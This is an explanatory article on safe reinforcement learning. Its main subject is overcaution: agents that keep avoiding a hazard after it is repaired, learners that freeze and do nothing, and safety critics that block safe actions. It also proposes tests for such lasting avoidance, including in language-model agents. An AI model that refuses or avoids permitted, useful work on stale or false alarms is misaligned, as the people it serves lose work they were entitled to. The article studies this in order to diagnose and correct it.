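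Real learners don't always go back. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in a maze with two paths to the goal. The agent used a Lagrangian method that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. On the short path, a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost very high. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit, so it was the right choice. When the guard was rare enough, however, the agent took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attributed this to an overestimate of the long path's cost.

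Their remedy is to explore with optimistic estimates. They train several critics on the same experience, and for exploration they use the average estimated cost minus a multiple of the disagreement between the critics. For example, if three critics estimate the corridor's slip rate at 2%, 10% and 18%, the average is 10% and the standard deviation is about 6.5%. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 3.5%, and the robot goes in. With this method, the agent in the maze found the long path. The method can't help when the critics all overestimate the risk by the same amount. If all three estimates are 10%, the result is still 10% and the robot stays out.

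*Constrained policy optimization*, or CPO, applies a limit on expected harm at every update. It searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit and differ only slightly from the current one. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO makes the change that reduces expected harm the most, regardless of reward.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, show how this can go wrong when the limit is zero. Their example amounts to a room with a reward inside, where one action is safe and another can cause harm. The best policy is to enter and act safely, which causes no harm. But an agent that is still learning sometimes picks the harmful action, and the quickest way to reduce harm is to enter less often. CPO therefore never raises the probability of entering, so an agent that starts by entering half the time can never collect more than half of the available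 reward.

Wagner and colleagues' own method requires each update to cut cost by only a fraction of the largest possible amount. The agent can use the rest of the update to change what it does inside the room. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version ends with the highest reward possible at zero cost.

Mani and colleagues used CPO to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it. As they lowered the cost limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also got worse at the task. At a limit of 0.01, roughly one drop in a hundred attempts, the agent learned nothing about turning the pen and ended up not moving at all, so it could gather no evidence about which movements were safe.

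Doing very little can also reduce an agent's costs unrelated to harm. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a target safely at the lowest running cost, such as energy. Their method lets the builder set a minimum probability of success. With the minimum at zero, a hopping robot stayed almost still, at minimal cost, and rarely reached the target. With a minimum between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the target at moderately higher cost. An evaluator who looked only at costs would have preferred the robot that stayed still.

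One way to avoid the problem is to tighten the limit on harm gradually. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of game-like environments that agents see as images, a Lagrangian agent under hard constraints learned a safe policy in only one environment. *HASARD* suggests starting with a generous limit and lowering it to zero. An agent trained this way could check whether its early predictions of harm were right while the limit still allowed some harm.

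### Teaching the agent how far away harm is

On the island, Mani and colleagues gave the agent the true distance to the water. In their other tasks, a second network, trained alongside the policy, learns from experience to predict how many steps separate a state from harm. After each attempt, the program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there until harm occurred, or with a fixed maximum if none did. The network learns to predict a probability for each range of steps, and the agent receives these probabilities as part of its observation. The rewards and the cost limit stay the same, and no action is forbidden.

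If the delivery robot slips on its third step into the corridor, the states leading up to the fall get the labels 3, 2 and 1. After ten trips through the corridor without a fall, most of the labels for those states are at the maximum, and the prediction shifts towards safety. Trips along the detour add no labels for those states, so the agent still has to go back into the corridor to correct its prediction. The method's advantage is that the agent can tell dangerous places from safe ones, so an accident in one place is less likely to make it avoid others.

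The table compares plain CPO with CPO plus the learned distances. Each value is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, with the spread after the ±.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with learned distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | Total reward per attempt | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 |
| | Drops during training | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
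| | Total cost | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | Total reward per attempt | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | Total reward per attempt | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 |
| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 |

Giving agents this information raised success in the driving task from about 9% to 47% and reduced total harm during learning by about a quarter. The spread of 0.34 is large for five runs, so the size of the gain in success is uncertain. But both averages improved in all four tasks, and also with three other safe-learning algorithms.

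The second network helped less when Mani and colleagues trained it only on runs of the current policy than when they included runs of earlier ones. Earlier policies may have visited places that the current one avoids, and records of those visits can still show that the places are safe. The program discards the oldest runs as new ones come in, so this evidence is eventually lost.

The method can also miss dangers that are many steps away. For example, the network rates the entrance to a long one-way track as safe even when the track ends in a hazard and the agent can no longer turn back.

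### Blocking actions that look risky

A *safety critic* is a learned model that predicts how likely an action is to lead to harm. Builders often combine it with a filter. The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) predicts the risk of every available action, discards those whose risk exceeds a threshold and picks the most valuable of the rest. If none remain, it takes the least risky action.

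Suppose the threshold is 8% and the critic estimates the corridor's risk at 12%, although the true rate is 2%. The filter then blocks every trip through the corridor, including the random ones that could have helped a robot trained with a penalty unlearn its avoidance. The critic gets no new data from the corridor, so its estimate stays too high unless experience elsewhere happens to lower it.

Logging the wrong action can add a further error. Suppose the robot proposes the corridor, the filter sends it along the detour, and the log pairs the proposed action with the detour's result. The log then contains a safe trip through the corridor that never happened. Such entries would weaken a true alarm as quickly as a false one. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the similar point that the critic that estimates reward should learn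 from the action the agent actually took.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the best task performance the agent can eventually reach. A critic that wrongly blocks the robot's best route isn't permissive enough, and learned critics do block safe actions.

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) examines a critic trained on related tasks. The critic flags an action as unsafe if its safety value is below the average for that state. If three harmless actions have values of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, it flags the last one. Every state therefore has an "unsafe" action unless all its actions have the same value. When the only reward is a distant goal, this can trap the agent in a safe region.

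Doan and colleagues added a check on the state, so their program consults the action critic only if the current state resembles remembered unsafe ones. In three grid worlds with lava to cross, their agent explored better and balanced safety and efficiency well. Mani and colleagues found overcaution with a different filter, conservative safety critics, which kept safety penalties low but made the agent worse at its task.

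The policy may also learn the critic's mistakes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), training encourages the policy to propose actions close to those the filter would allow, so the filter intervenes less often and makes smaller corrections. But if the critic misjudges a safe corridor as dangerous, the policy can learn to avoid it too, and may keep avoiding it after the filter is removed. An evaluator who sees few interventions also can't tell whether the critic has become less strict or the policy has stopped proposing the corridor. *FAITH* (2026) keeps the policy more separate from the critic by training the policy only on reward and leaving the filter in place after training. If somebody later corrects the critic, the policy should have less avoidance to unlearn, although it will still lack experience of whatever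 the filter used to block.

### Fear that fades as outcomes become predictable

A fear signal can influence an agent's choices without forbidding any of them. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents a learned tendency to approach or avoid places according to radio cues. These agents learned faster and more safely than standard learners and spent less time in highly uncertain regions. However, those regions are where an agent could learn the most about whether its alarms are justified.

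Shan and colleagues describe an earlier model called PAL, short for Pavlovian avoidance learning, which Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) present in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. PAL has two learning systems. One estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The other learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and this fear pushes the agent towards withdrawal. A weight ω combines them:

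score of an action = (1 − ω) × its learned value + ω × the push from fear

PAL sets the weight by taking a running average of the size of its prediction errors, multiplying it by a constant and capping the result at 1. Fear is therefore strongest early, when outcomes are surprising, and weakens as they become predictable.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a grid with a goal worth 1 and painful cells worth −0.1 each. Raising the fixed weight on fear, ω, at first reduced the agent's pain but made its journeys longer. At ω = 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both pain and journey length. With the flexible weight, the agent was almost as safe as with a fixed weight of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps.

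A second simulation shows how constant fear affects learning. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm holds a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but the path to the right inflicts at least 0.5 in pain. An agent without fear chose the two sides about equally often. With a strong fixed fear, the agent avoided the painful cells, and the value of the larger reward hardly spread back to the cells leading to it.

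Flexible fear would only partly help the delivery robot. The detour always earns 6, so after enough detours the prediction errors shrink to almost nothing. If one running average covers all its choices, the weight on fear shrinks too, even though the robot hasn't been back to the corridor. The choice then depends on the learned values, so the robot still stays away if the slip has also pulled the corridor's value below 6. The fear also fades without any evidence from the corridor, so it would fade just the same if the pipe were still leaking.

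Randomness can also keep fear going indefinitely. In the grid, one move in ten went wrong at random, and ω levelled off at 0.42. Experience can't make a random slip predictable, so a robot that regularly used a corridor with a known and acceptable 5% slip rate would keep some of its fear. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, note the related limitation that methods of this type need little computation but steer the agent's experience towards predictable regions, which makes the agent safer but less efficient.

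The evidence that people adjust fear in this way is limited. In a virtual-reality experiment, 28 volunteers had to touch or withdraw from jellyfish to avoid shocks. A model with flexible fear fitted their choices better than one with fixed fear, but direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect.

Fear can make an agent ask for help instead of withdrawing. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate fear as a weighted sum of predicted harm and the model's uncertainty. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the system learns from a recording of what the expert does. In simulations and tests with real mobile robots, this reduced safety violations while task performance stayed comparable to that of strong alternatives. A recording of the expert driving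 the delivery robot through the corridor would contain the evidence that a blocking filter keeps out, but the robot would learn nothing new about the corridor if the expert also took the detour.

### Never trying a punished action again

The A-learning algorithm in Ameloot's *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) goes furthest in the other direction, because it never reverses what the agent learns from harm. The agent sees the world as a set of features, such as "grey tiles" or "handrail", and at first every feature permits every action. The agent picks any action that at least one visible feature permits. If the action leads to harm, or to a state with no permitted actions, the algorithm permanently deletes that action from every feature that was visible when the agent chose it.

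Suppose the robot slips while driving forward in a corridor with grey tiles and a blue door. It then removes "forward" from the actions that each of those two features permits. In another corridor whose only feature is grey tiles, the robot can no longer drive forward, even if the floor is dry. If that corridor also has a handrail, the robot can still drive forward, because "handrail" still permits it. How far a false alarm spreads therefore depends on which features the builder chose.

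In return, A-learning guarantees that the agent will eventually avoid harm for good, provided the features allow some way of behaving that never leads to harm. The algorithm never deletes that way of behaving, and the number of possible deletions is finite, so the agent eventually stops making them and comes to no further harm. The guarantee is of little use when every option carries some risk. If the robot also slips on one detour in a thousand, A-learning will eventually delete the detour too, leaving the robot with no permitted actions.

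Ameloot argues for permanent deletion using hazards that come and go. In his example, one action always earns 1. The other earns 5 many times in a row, then loses 10 the same number of times, and the cycle repeats. It loses 2.5 on average, but a value learner with a fixed learning rate follows the latest run of results and never settles on avoiding it. A-learning drops it after the first bad outcome. But no later observation can correct a false alarm. After the plumber fixes the pipe, even a thousand forced clear trips wouldn't make the agent choose the corridor again.

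Pessimistic learning is a milder way of giving bad outcomes extra weight. Mahajan and Seymour describe a rule that values the next state as

(1 − β) × value of its best action + β × value of its worst action

where β sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where the detour is worth 6 and the corridor −10. An ordinary learner values the junction at 6, because it expects to choose the detour. With β = 0.5, the junction is worth −2, and the robot may start to avoid the junction itself. Visiting the junction again wouldn't correct this unless the robot also entered the corridor. Mahajan and Seymour report that other researchers have used this rule to explain how fear in anxiety disorders spreads to situations far from the threat.

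### When one failure is too many

For some hazards, permanent avoidance is reasonable. Wagner and colleagues argue that a robot near people must avoid collisions and that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They want a cost limit of exactly zero, because any higher limit explicitly permits some catastrophic failure.

Builders also have to worry about agents underestimating danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason why constrained learners exceed their limits during training. Its method stores unsafe states, adds extra cost in the regions around them, and corrects for the bias this creates. Violations fell significantly, while task performance stayed comparable to that of other methods.

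A severe hazard in the corridor would greatly change the calculation. Suppose a fall destroys the robot, which would otherwise make 10,000 more deliveries worth at least 6 points each. A fall then loses at least 60,000 points, and the corridor is worth using only if the slip rate is below about 1 in 15,000. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the robot would need about 45,000 clear trips, more than four times the deliveries it has left. It therefore can't correct a false alarm of this kind by trying the corridor, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the pipe.

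Simulation is another possible source. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or in a controlled environment, where accidents do no lasting damage. Learning safely in the real world is harder. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), most theoretical guarantees cover only the final policy, and safety during learning typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from.

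*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes that assumption. In the real world, the agent tracks its costs and falls back on the safe policy when necessary. It tries riskier behaviour only inside a learned model. That protects the robot, but the model's accuracy depends on the robot's experience. If the robot has entered the corridor once and slipped, the simulated corridor may be as slippery as the robot's false alarm suggests.

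## Testing whether avoidance lasts longer than the hazard

To test whether avoidance persists, an evaluator trains an agent with the hazard present, removes the hazard, then lets the agent keep learning and counts how often it returns to what it had avoided. With the delivery robot, the evaluator lets the pipe leak until the robot reliably takes the detour, repairs the pipe, and logs the route of every later delivery.

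The count needs a comparison, because agents don't always choose the better route even where nothing bad has happened to them. A second robot should therefore make the same number of deliveries in a building where the pipe never leaked. If both robots end up using the corridor on 70% of trips, the first has recovered, and the leak doesn't explain why it avoids the corridor on the other 30%. It also helps to run a third robot whose pipe keeps leaking. If that robot returns to the corridor as often as the first, the repair can't explain the first robot's return.

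The agent has to keep learning during the test. Builders often freeze an agent's learning or stop its random exploration before they deploy it. A robot whose learning is frozen will take the detour forever unless it can detect the repair, so its builder needs no test to predict that the avoidance will persist.

The log should also record what happened on each visit, to distinguish a robot that has never re-entered the repaired corridor, and so has no evidence that it is safe, from one that still prefers the detour after fifty clear trips. Ball and Gunaydin draw a similar distinction between animals that kept avoiding during extinction training, and so had few chances to learn that the threat was gone, and animals whose avoidance may have become a habit.

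Some rats kept avoiding despite plenty of evidence that the shocks had stopped. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, 37% of rats trained to avoid for 8 days still avoided after the shock-free sessions behind a barrier, compared with 75% of those trained for 20 days.

### An electrode disconnected in full view

*Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of the removal test that compared 25 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) to 25 without it. People with OCD typically feel urges to take irrational or excessive precautions.

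*Failure Modes of the Will*, an editorial on a later experiment by the same group, describes the procedure. One picture warned of a shock to the left wrist, another of a shock to the right wrist, and a third meant safety. Participants could cancel a shock by pressing the foot pedal on the same side in time. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on the left wrist in full view. They told participants that no more shocks could reach that wrist and that they now only had to avoid shocks to the right wrist. Then they showed the pictures again and counted how often people still pressed the left pedal.

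After only a few training trials, both groups could stop themselves from pressing needlessly. After another 30 trials per picture, the people with OCD were more than four times as likely as the others to keep pressing. Yet they didn't expect a shock any more than the others did, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, was no different. Needless pressing was associated with an urge to press. The participants knew the hazard was gone, so a shortage of evidence can't explain this result.

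The group repeated the experiment in *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, with 37 patients, 33 healthy people and 40 training trials per picture. The patients again pressed more for the disconnected wrist, but only 15 of the 37 made any needless presses.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to turn avoidance into a habit in healthy people through long practice, and failed. In one experiment, 74 students had either 2 or 33 training trials per cue. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist, the students cut their presses for that wrist by 74% on average and their presses for the other wrist by only 2%. Longer training made no significant difference to this pattern. In another experiment, which used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per cue, more training also had no consistent effect.

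De Wit and colleagues therefore favour a different explanation of the OCD results, that patients have trouble acting on what they know but have no stronger habits than other people. The review *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* still treats the original finding as consistent with a shift towards habit. Either way, the experiments on healthy people give a builder no reason to assume that longer training alone will make avoidance persist, although it did in the rats.

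In the human test, the experimenters announced that the hazard was gone and then gave no shocks for any picture, so that nobody could learn anything new during the test. They were measuring whether knowing the hazard was gone controlled people's behaviour, whereas the robot has to discover the repair for itself.

An evaluator can run both versions of this test on a language-model agent. The evaluator can either tell the agent that a faulty tool has been repaired and check its next choice, or say nothing and see whether it ever tries the tool again. An agent that fails only the silent version lacks evidence that the tool now works. If it also fails after a clear and trustworthy announcement, its learned avoidance is overriding what it has just read.

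### Five clear trips in two hundred

How long should the silent version run? Suppose the robot's estimate for the corridor is 10, because it has never slipped there, and its learning rate is 0.2. Then it slips. The prediction error is −40 − 10 = −50, and the new estimate is

10 + 0.2 × (−50) = 0

The detour is worth 6, so the robot switches to it. That night the plumber repairs the pipe, and from then on every corridor trip would earn 10. Each clear trip would close a fifth of the gap between the estimate and 10, so five trips would raise the estimate to 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and then 6.7, which is above the detour's 6.

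Now let the robot explore on 5% of its trips by choosing between the two routes at random. Half of those choices go to the corridor, so the robot enters it on 2.5% of trips. The expected wait for five entries is

5 / 0.025 = 200 trips

The robot takes the detour on about 195 of those trips and loses 4 points each time, or 780 points in total. The slip itself cut its score by only 50 points compared with a clear trip. Most of the loss from this accident therefore comes after the repair.

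The wait also varies widely between robots because it depends on chance. About one robot in twenty would need more than 360 trips. If an evaluator stopped after 50 trips, fewer than one robot in a hundred would have returned, and the evaluator might mistake slow recovery for permanent avoidance. The wait gets longer if the agent explores less or has more options to explore. With twenty routes instead of two, one exploratory trip in twenty would use the corridor on average, and the expected wait would be 2,000 trips.

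The right benchmark is a comparison robot with the same exploration settings. It would use the corridor on 97.5% of trips, because exploration sometimes sends it along the detour. A fully recovered robot should therefore reach 97.5%, not 100%.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

The hot stove effect preserves only the robot's pessimistic errors, because a robot that overrates the corridor keeps going there and soon corrects its estimate. Denrell and March show that this biases learners against options that are risky or new. Unlike the corridor, the detour can't give a misleading first impression, because it always earns 6.

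Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower or less precise, or when the learner's memory is less reliable. With a learning rate of 0.05, one slip would lower the robot's estimate from 10 to only 7.5, and the robot would keep using the corridor. But these same conditions make learners more likely to stick with options that really are bad. If the pipe leaks badly enough to make the robot slip on one trip in five, the corridor is worth 0, and the slow learner will usually need at least two slips close together before it leaves.

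Denrell proved that the bias also affects learners with a fixed learning rate, such as the robot. If such a learner starts with a correct estimate and then samples an option more when its estimate is higher, its final estimate will be too low on average.

Suppose the corridor has a slip rate of 2% and a true value of 9, and each robot in a fleet starts with an estimate of 9 and a learning rate of 0.2. After one trip, a robot's estimate is 9.2 if the trip was clear and −0.8 if it slipped. The robots that had a clear trip then make ten more trips, while those that slipped make only one more. The first group ends with an average estimate of 9.02 and the second with 1.16. The fleet's average is 8.86, slightly below the true value, and nearly all of the error comes from the few robots that slipped on their first trip. If those robots had also made ten more trips, their average estimate would have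 risen to about 7.9 and the fleet's average would have been exactly 9.

In Denrell's calculations for learners that average their payoffs, the bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs and disappears as samples accumulate. Rare, severe hazards produce a wide spread, and an agent that has learned to fear them collects few more samples.

The comparison group in a removal test consists of robots that never encountered the leak. If the repaired corridor still has a slip rate of 1%, some of these robots will slip by chance and start avoiding the corridor too. The evaluator needs enough robots in both groups to distinguish the effect of the leak from the effect of these chance slips.

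### When the best possible learner gives up

Meacham and Bergstrom (2018) show in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* that even the best possible learning rule leaves some learners wrongly pessimistic.

The learner is a fox that encounters a series of burrows. At each one, it can dig or walk away. Digging yields +1 if the burrow holds a rabbit and −1 if it holds a badger, and walking away yields 0. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good world and three quarters in a bad one. The fox knows that both worlds are equally likely but doesn't know which one it lives in, and it learns only by digging. At each step, it has a 5% chance of dying from causes unrelated to badgers.

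Because badgers are three times as common in the bad world, each badger triples the odds that the world is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox puts the chance of a bad world at 75%. Digging the next burrow would lose it 0.25 points on average, but the best strategy is still to dig, since the fox could profit for a long time from finding out that the world is good. Once the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits, the chance of a bad world reaches 90% and the fox should stop digging permanently.

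In a good world, the probability that badgers ever lead by one is 1/3, by a standard result on random walks, and the probability that they ever lead by two is (1/3)² = 1/9. This agrees with Meacham and Bergstrom's finding that, after 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in the good world wrongly thought it was probably bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in the bad world made the opposite mistake, because a fox that wrongly thinks the world is good keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

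A more optimistic rule would leave fewer foxes as pessimists, but foxes would do worse on average because those in the bad world would dig up more badgers. Meacham and Bergstrom also varied the badger rates, and in over 93% of the combinations they tried, mistakes were more common in the good world than in the bad one.

Warning signs help only partly. In a second version of the model, the fox can listen at the burrow before it digs. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good world but only slightly louder in the bad world, and the fox has to learn which world it is in. Listening gives it a little information even when it walks away, so it can't stay stuck forever. Still, after 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in the good world were wrongly pessimistic, compared with 4.5% in the bad world that were wrongly optimistic. A robot with a camera at the corridor entrance could likewise become too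 sensitive to harmless shiny patches on the floor.

The model predicts that exposure should help the pessimists. By the odds above, a fox that has just given up needs to find a rabbit on only one forced dig, and in the good world three burrows out of four hold one. After that find, its estimate falls back to 75% and it starts digging again without being forced.

The fox's world never changes, which limits what the model can tell us about the removal test. If all the badgers left after the fox had given up, it would avoid burrows for the rest of its life, which would be reasonable given its belief that worlds don't change. A robot that avoids a repaired corridor may also be acting reasonably if no hazard ever ended during its training. The test is fairer if the pipe breaks and the plumber repairs it several times during training, so that the robot has had a chance to learn that hazards can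 end.

### Reinforcement learners after the penalty is gone

The calculations so far show that avoidance should outlast the hazard, but only experiments can show whether it does in agents with neural networks. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) tested this by removing the hazard, as part of a larger project that imitated seven psychological disorders in simulated agents.

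The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the agent's choices. Prasad's version also gives the critic six numbers, called appraisals, that summarise the agent's situation. One of them, "coping potential", falls when threats come into view. To produce something like anxiety, Prasad subtracted points whenever coping potential was low.

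The main test used a grid with two equally distant goals. The valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava. The other was worth only 15% as much but had an open approach. Ordinary PPO agents chose the risky route at a rate of 0.73. As Prasad raised the penalty through four levels, this rate fell to 0.43, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00, although the agents could still reach a goal.

Prasad also tested whether any penalty of that size would have had the same effect. In one test, the program shuffled the appraisals so that the agents lost just as many points, but at moments unrelated to the threats around them. These agents went back to the risky route, as did agents in two similar tests. The avoidance therefore depended on the link between the penalty and visible threats.

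For the removal test, Prasad continued training agents that had learned under the most severe penalty. One group kept the penalty, a second had it removed, and a third received a treatment modelled on exposure with response prevention. The treated agents lost points for using the *safe* route, and this new penalty gradually faded to zero. Prasad then tested them in the original grid without any added penalty.

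| Agents | Rate of choosing the risky route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, never penalised | 0.73 |
| PPO with the appraisal critic, never penalised | 0.53 |
| Severe penalty | 0.00 |
| Severe penalty, then more training with the penalty kept | 0.00 |
| Severe penalty, then more training without it | 0.20 ± 0.39 |
| Severe penalty, then a fading penalty on the safe route | 0.93 ± 0.13 |

The ± values are 95% confidence intervals. Removing the penalty mostly failed to bring the agents back to the feared route, but penalising the safe route worked. Prasad had first tried a bonus for reaching the feared route, which failed because the avoidant agents never went there to collect it.

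A second experiment is closer to the delivery robot case. Prasad put a shock tile on the short route to a goal and left a long, safe detour open. Agents trained with the strongest shock stopped using the short route. After Prasad removed the shock, they used the short route at a rate of 0.20, which rose to 0.90 after the exposure treatment.

Prasad simulated other disorders by giving some agents a bonus for repeated checking, others a bonus for visiting a "drug" tile, and others a penalty for *not* having threats in view, which drove them into the lava. All three behaviours stopped once Prasad removed the cause. Those agents kept doing what used to increase their reward, so they immediately found out that it no longer did. The avoidant agents had no such opportunity. Failure to recover wasn't limited to fear, since it also occurred in agents trained to care little about distant rewards. They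 kept taking a small nearby reward and had little reason to discover that they would now do better by walking further.

### How far to trust the result

The removal arm had only five agents. Their average of 0.20 ± 0.39 is what would result if one agent returned completely and the other four never did. The interval extends to 0.59, so it includes the 0.53 for never-penalised agents with the same critic. Those agents are a fairer comparison than ordinary PPO, which lacks the appraisals. On these numbers alone, chance could explain the gap between the agents whose penalty was removed and the agents that never had one.

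The evidence for a difference between the two treatments is stronger. The exposure arm had 15 agents, and its figures match 14 complete recoveries and one failure. If exposure and removal worked equally well, a difference as large as 14 out of 15 recovering after exposure and 1 out of 5 after removal would occur in only about 1 in 200 experiments. The shock experiment showed the same pattern, with figures that match 9 out of 10 recovering after exposure and 1 out of 5 after removal.

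The penalty is also artificial. The lava was there throughout. These agents feared the corridor more than ordinary agents did because a programmer deducted points for having a threat in view, not because of any accident, and the programmer later removed the deduction. An agent that learned the same caution from real falls might keep it for a longer or shorter time. The shock tile is a better model of an accident, although Prasad also chose the number that produces its effect. Prasad set the strength of the exposure penalty after a short search, so another task might need a different value.

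Prasad argues that the safe route keeps working, so the agents never meet the evidence that would correct them. This fits the arithmetic of the corridor, and the success of forced exposure supports it. But PPO is an actor-critic method, so the actor might also keep preferring the safe route after the critic has been corrected, and rates of route choice can't distinguish between these explanations. Counting how often each agent entered the corridor during the extra training would help, as would a longer run, since the robot with two routes needed 200 trips on average.

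The bonus probably failed more because of how the robot explores than because it was a bonus. Suppose someone offers the delivery robot 100 extra points for entering the corridor. With 5% exploration, it will enter once in 40 trips on average. That visit would raise its estimate for the corridor from 0 to 22, well above the detour's 6. The bonus would work, but only after a wait, and an agent that explores less might never collect it. A penalty on the detour acts immediately because the robot already takes the detour. If the robot loses 10 extra points on each detour, its estimate for the detour drops below 0 after five trips, and it tries the corridor next.

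Treated agents chose the risky route more often than agents that had never been anxious, at a rate of 0.93 compared with 0.73. In this grid, that was an improvement. The route led to a far better goal, and agents with a bonus for exploring took it every time and always reached a goal. This means that even the agents that had never been anxious were too cautious.

The delivery robot could overshoot in a similar way by learning a new false value for the detour. After five penalised detours, it estimates the detour's value at about −0.7, although the true value without the penalty is still 6. Once it returns to the corridor, it rarely takes the detour and so rarely corrects that estimate. If the pipe broke again and the corridor became worth 0, the robot might now stay in the corridor too long. An evaluator could test whether Prasad's treatment restores normal judgement or teaches a new preference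 by giving it to agents that never had the original penalty. If they also rose to 0.93, the treatment would be teaching a preference regardless of the agent's history.

Prasad also tried to produce anxiety in agents that used a standard network without appraisals and saw a 3D world through first-person images. The penalty had no effect at any strength, because agents took the safe route every time even without it. This null result doesn't count against the grid findings, but it means that nobody has yet used this method to show persistent avoidance outside simple grids. The main text and the appendix differ on whether the 3D experiment used five or three agents per condition, though both report the same null result. Before running a removal test, an evaluator should check that agents without induced anxiety take the risky route often enough for avoidance to be visible.

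### A detour that the programmer wrote in

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a simulated agent that seems to have the same fault. The agent searches for food on a 10 × 10 map. It can see all the food but can't tell which pieces are poisonous. After a bad meal, it marks cells in its memory, and its route planner adds a penalty for crossing them.

In one recorded decision, the agent took a 12-move path to food it could have reached in 10. The memory marks accounted for about 8 of the chosen path's planned cost of 20. In another, it went to food five moves away instead of food four moves away. Eaten food disappears and new food appears at a random place, so the marks can keep the agent away from places where there is no longer any poison.

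These are illustrations, not evidence that agents acquire phobias through learning. Howard built the lasting memory into the planner, so detours of this kind follow from the design. Howard did not compare the agent with one that had never eaten poison, or test how long the avoidance would last once the map no longer contained any poison.

The example does show an advantage of planners that keep remembered harm as a separate cost. Howard's log splits the cost of each route into distance, memory and other terms, so an evaluator can see how much memory contributes to a detour. The evaluator could also set the memory term to zero and check whether the agent takes the shorter path. A neural network like those in Prasad's agents has no such term, so the evaluator has to infer the cause of a detour from behaviour after the hazard has gone.

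## Testing whether the agent forgets a hazard that is still there

A robot that returns to the corridor after the plumber's repair may have discovered that the floor is dry, or it may have forgotten that the floor was wet. To distinguish these cases, the removal test includes another robot whose corridor still has a leaking pipe. If that robot also returns, it has forgotten a hazard that is still there, which is the opposite fault to persistence.

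*Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) describes *catastrophic forgetting* as a sudden, drastic drop in a neural network's performance in familiar situations while it learns something new. Hazards are especially easy to forget because the better an agent avoids one, the fewer examples of it appear in the agent's training data.

### How a network loses a lesson

An agent that keeps its value estimates in a table has a separate entry for each action in each place, and an entry changes only when it tries that action there. Marks on a map, like those in Howard's planner, have the same property. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so learning about one place can change its estimate for another.

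A small model shows how this happens. Suppose a building has ten corridors, and the robot estimates the value of each by adding two weights, one shared by all corridors and one specific to that corridor. All the weights start at 5, so every estimate starts at 10. One corridor has a leak and a slip rate of 14%, so its true value is 3.

1. The robot works only in the leaky corridor until its estimate there settles at 3. Training splits the drop of 7 equally between the two weights, so both fall to 1.5. The nine dry corridors still have their own weights of 5, and their estimates are now 6.5.
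2. The detour is worth 6, so the robot avoids the leaky corridor and uses the dry ones. They are really worth 10, so their estimates rise by 3.5. The shared weight changes on every trip and each corridor's own weight on only one trip in nine. The shared weight therefore rises by 3.15 and the others by 0.35 each.
3. The shared weight is now 4.65, and the estimate for the leaky corridor is 4.65 + 1.5 = 6.15. This is above 6, so the robot drives back into the leak.

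With a table, the estimate for the leaky corridor would have stayed at 3. If training had kept including old trips through that corridor, the small model could also have got all ten corridors right, with a shared weight of 4.65 and a weight of −1.65 for the leaky one.

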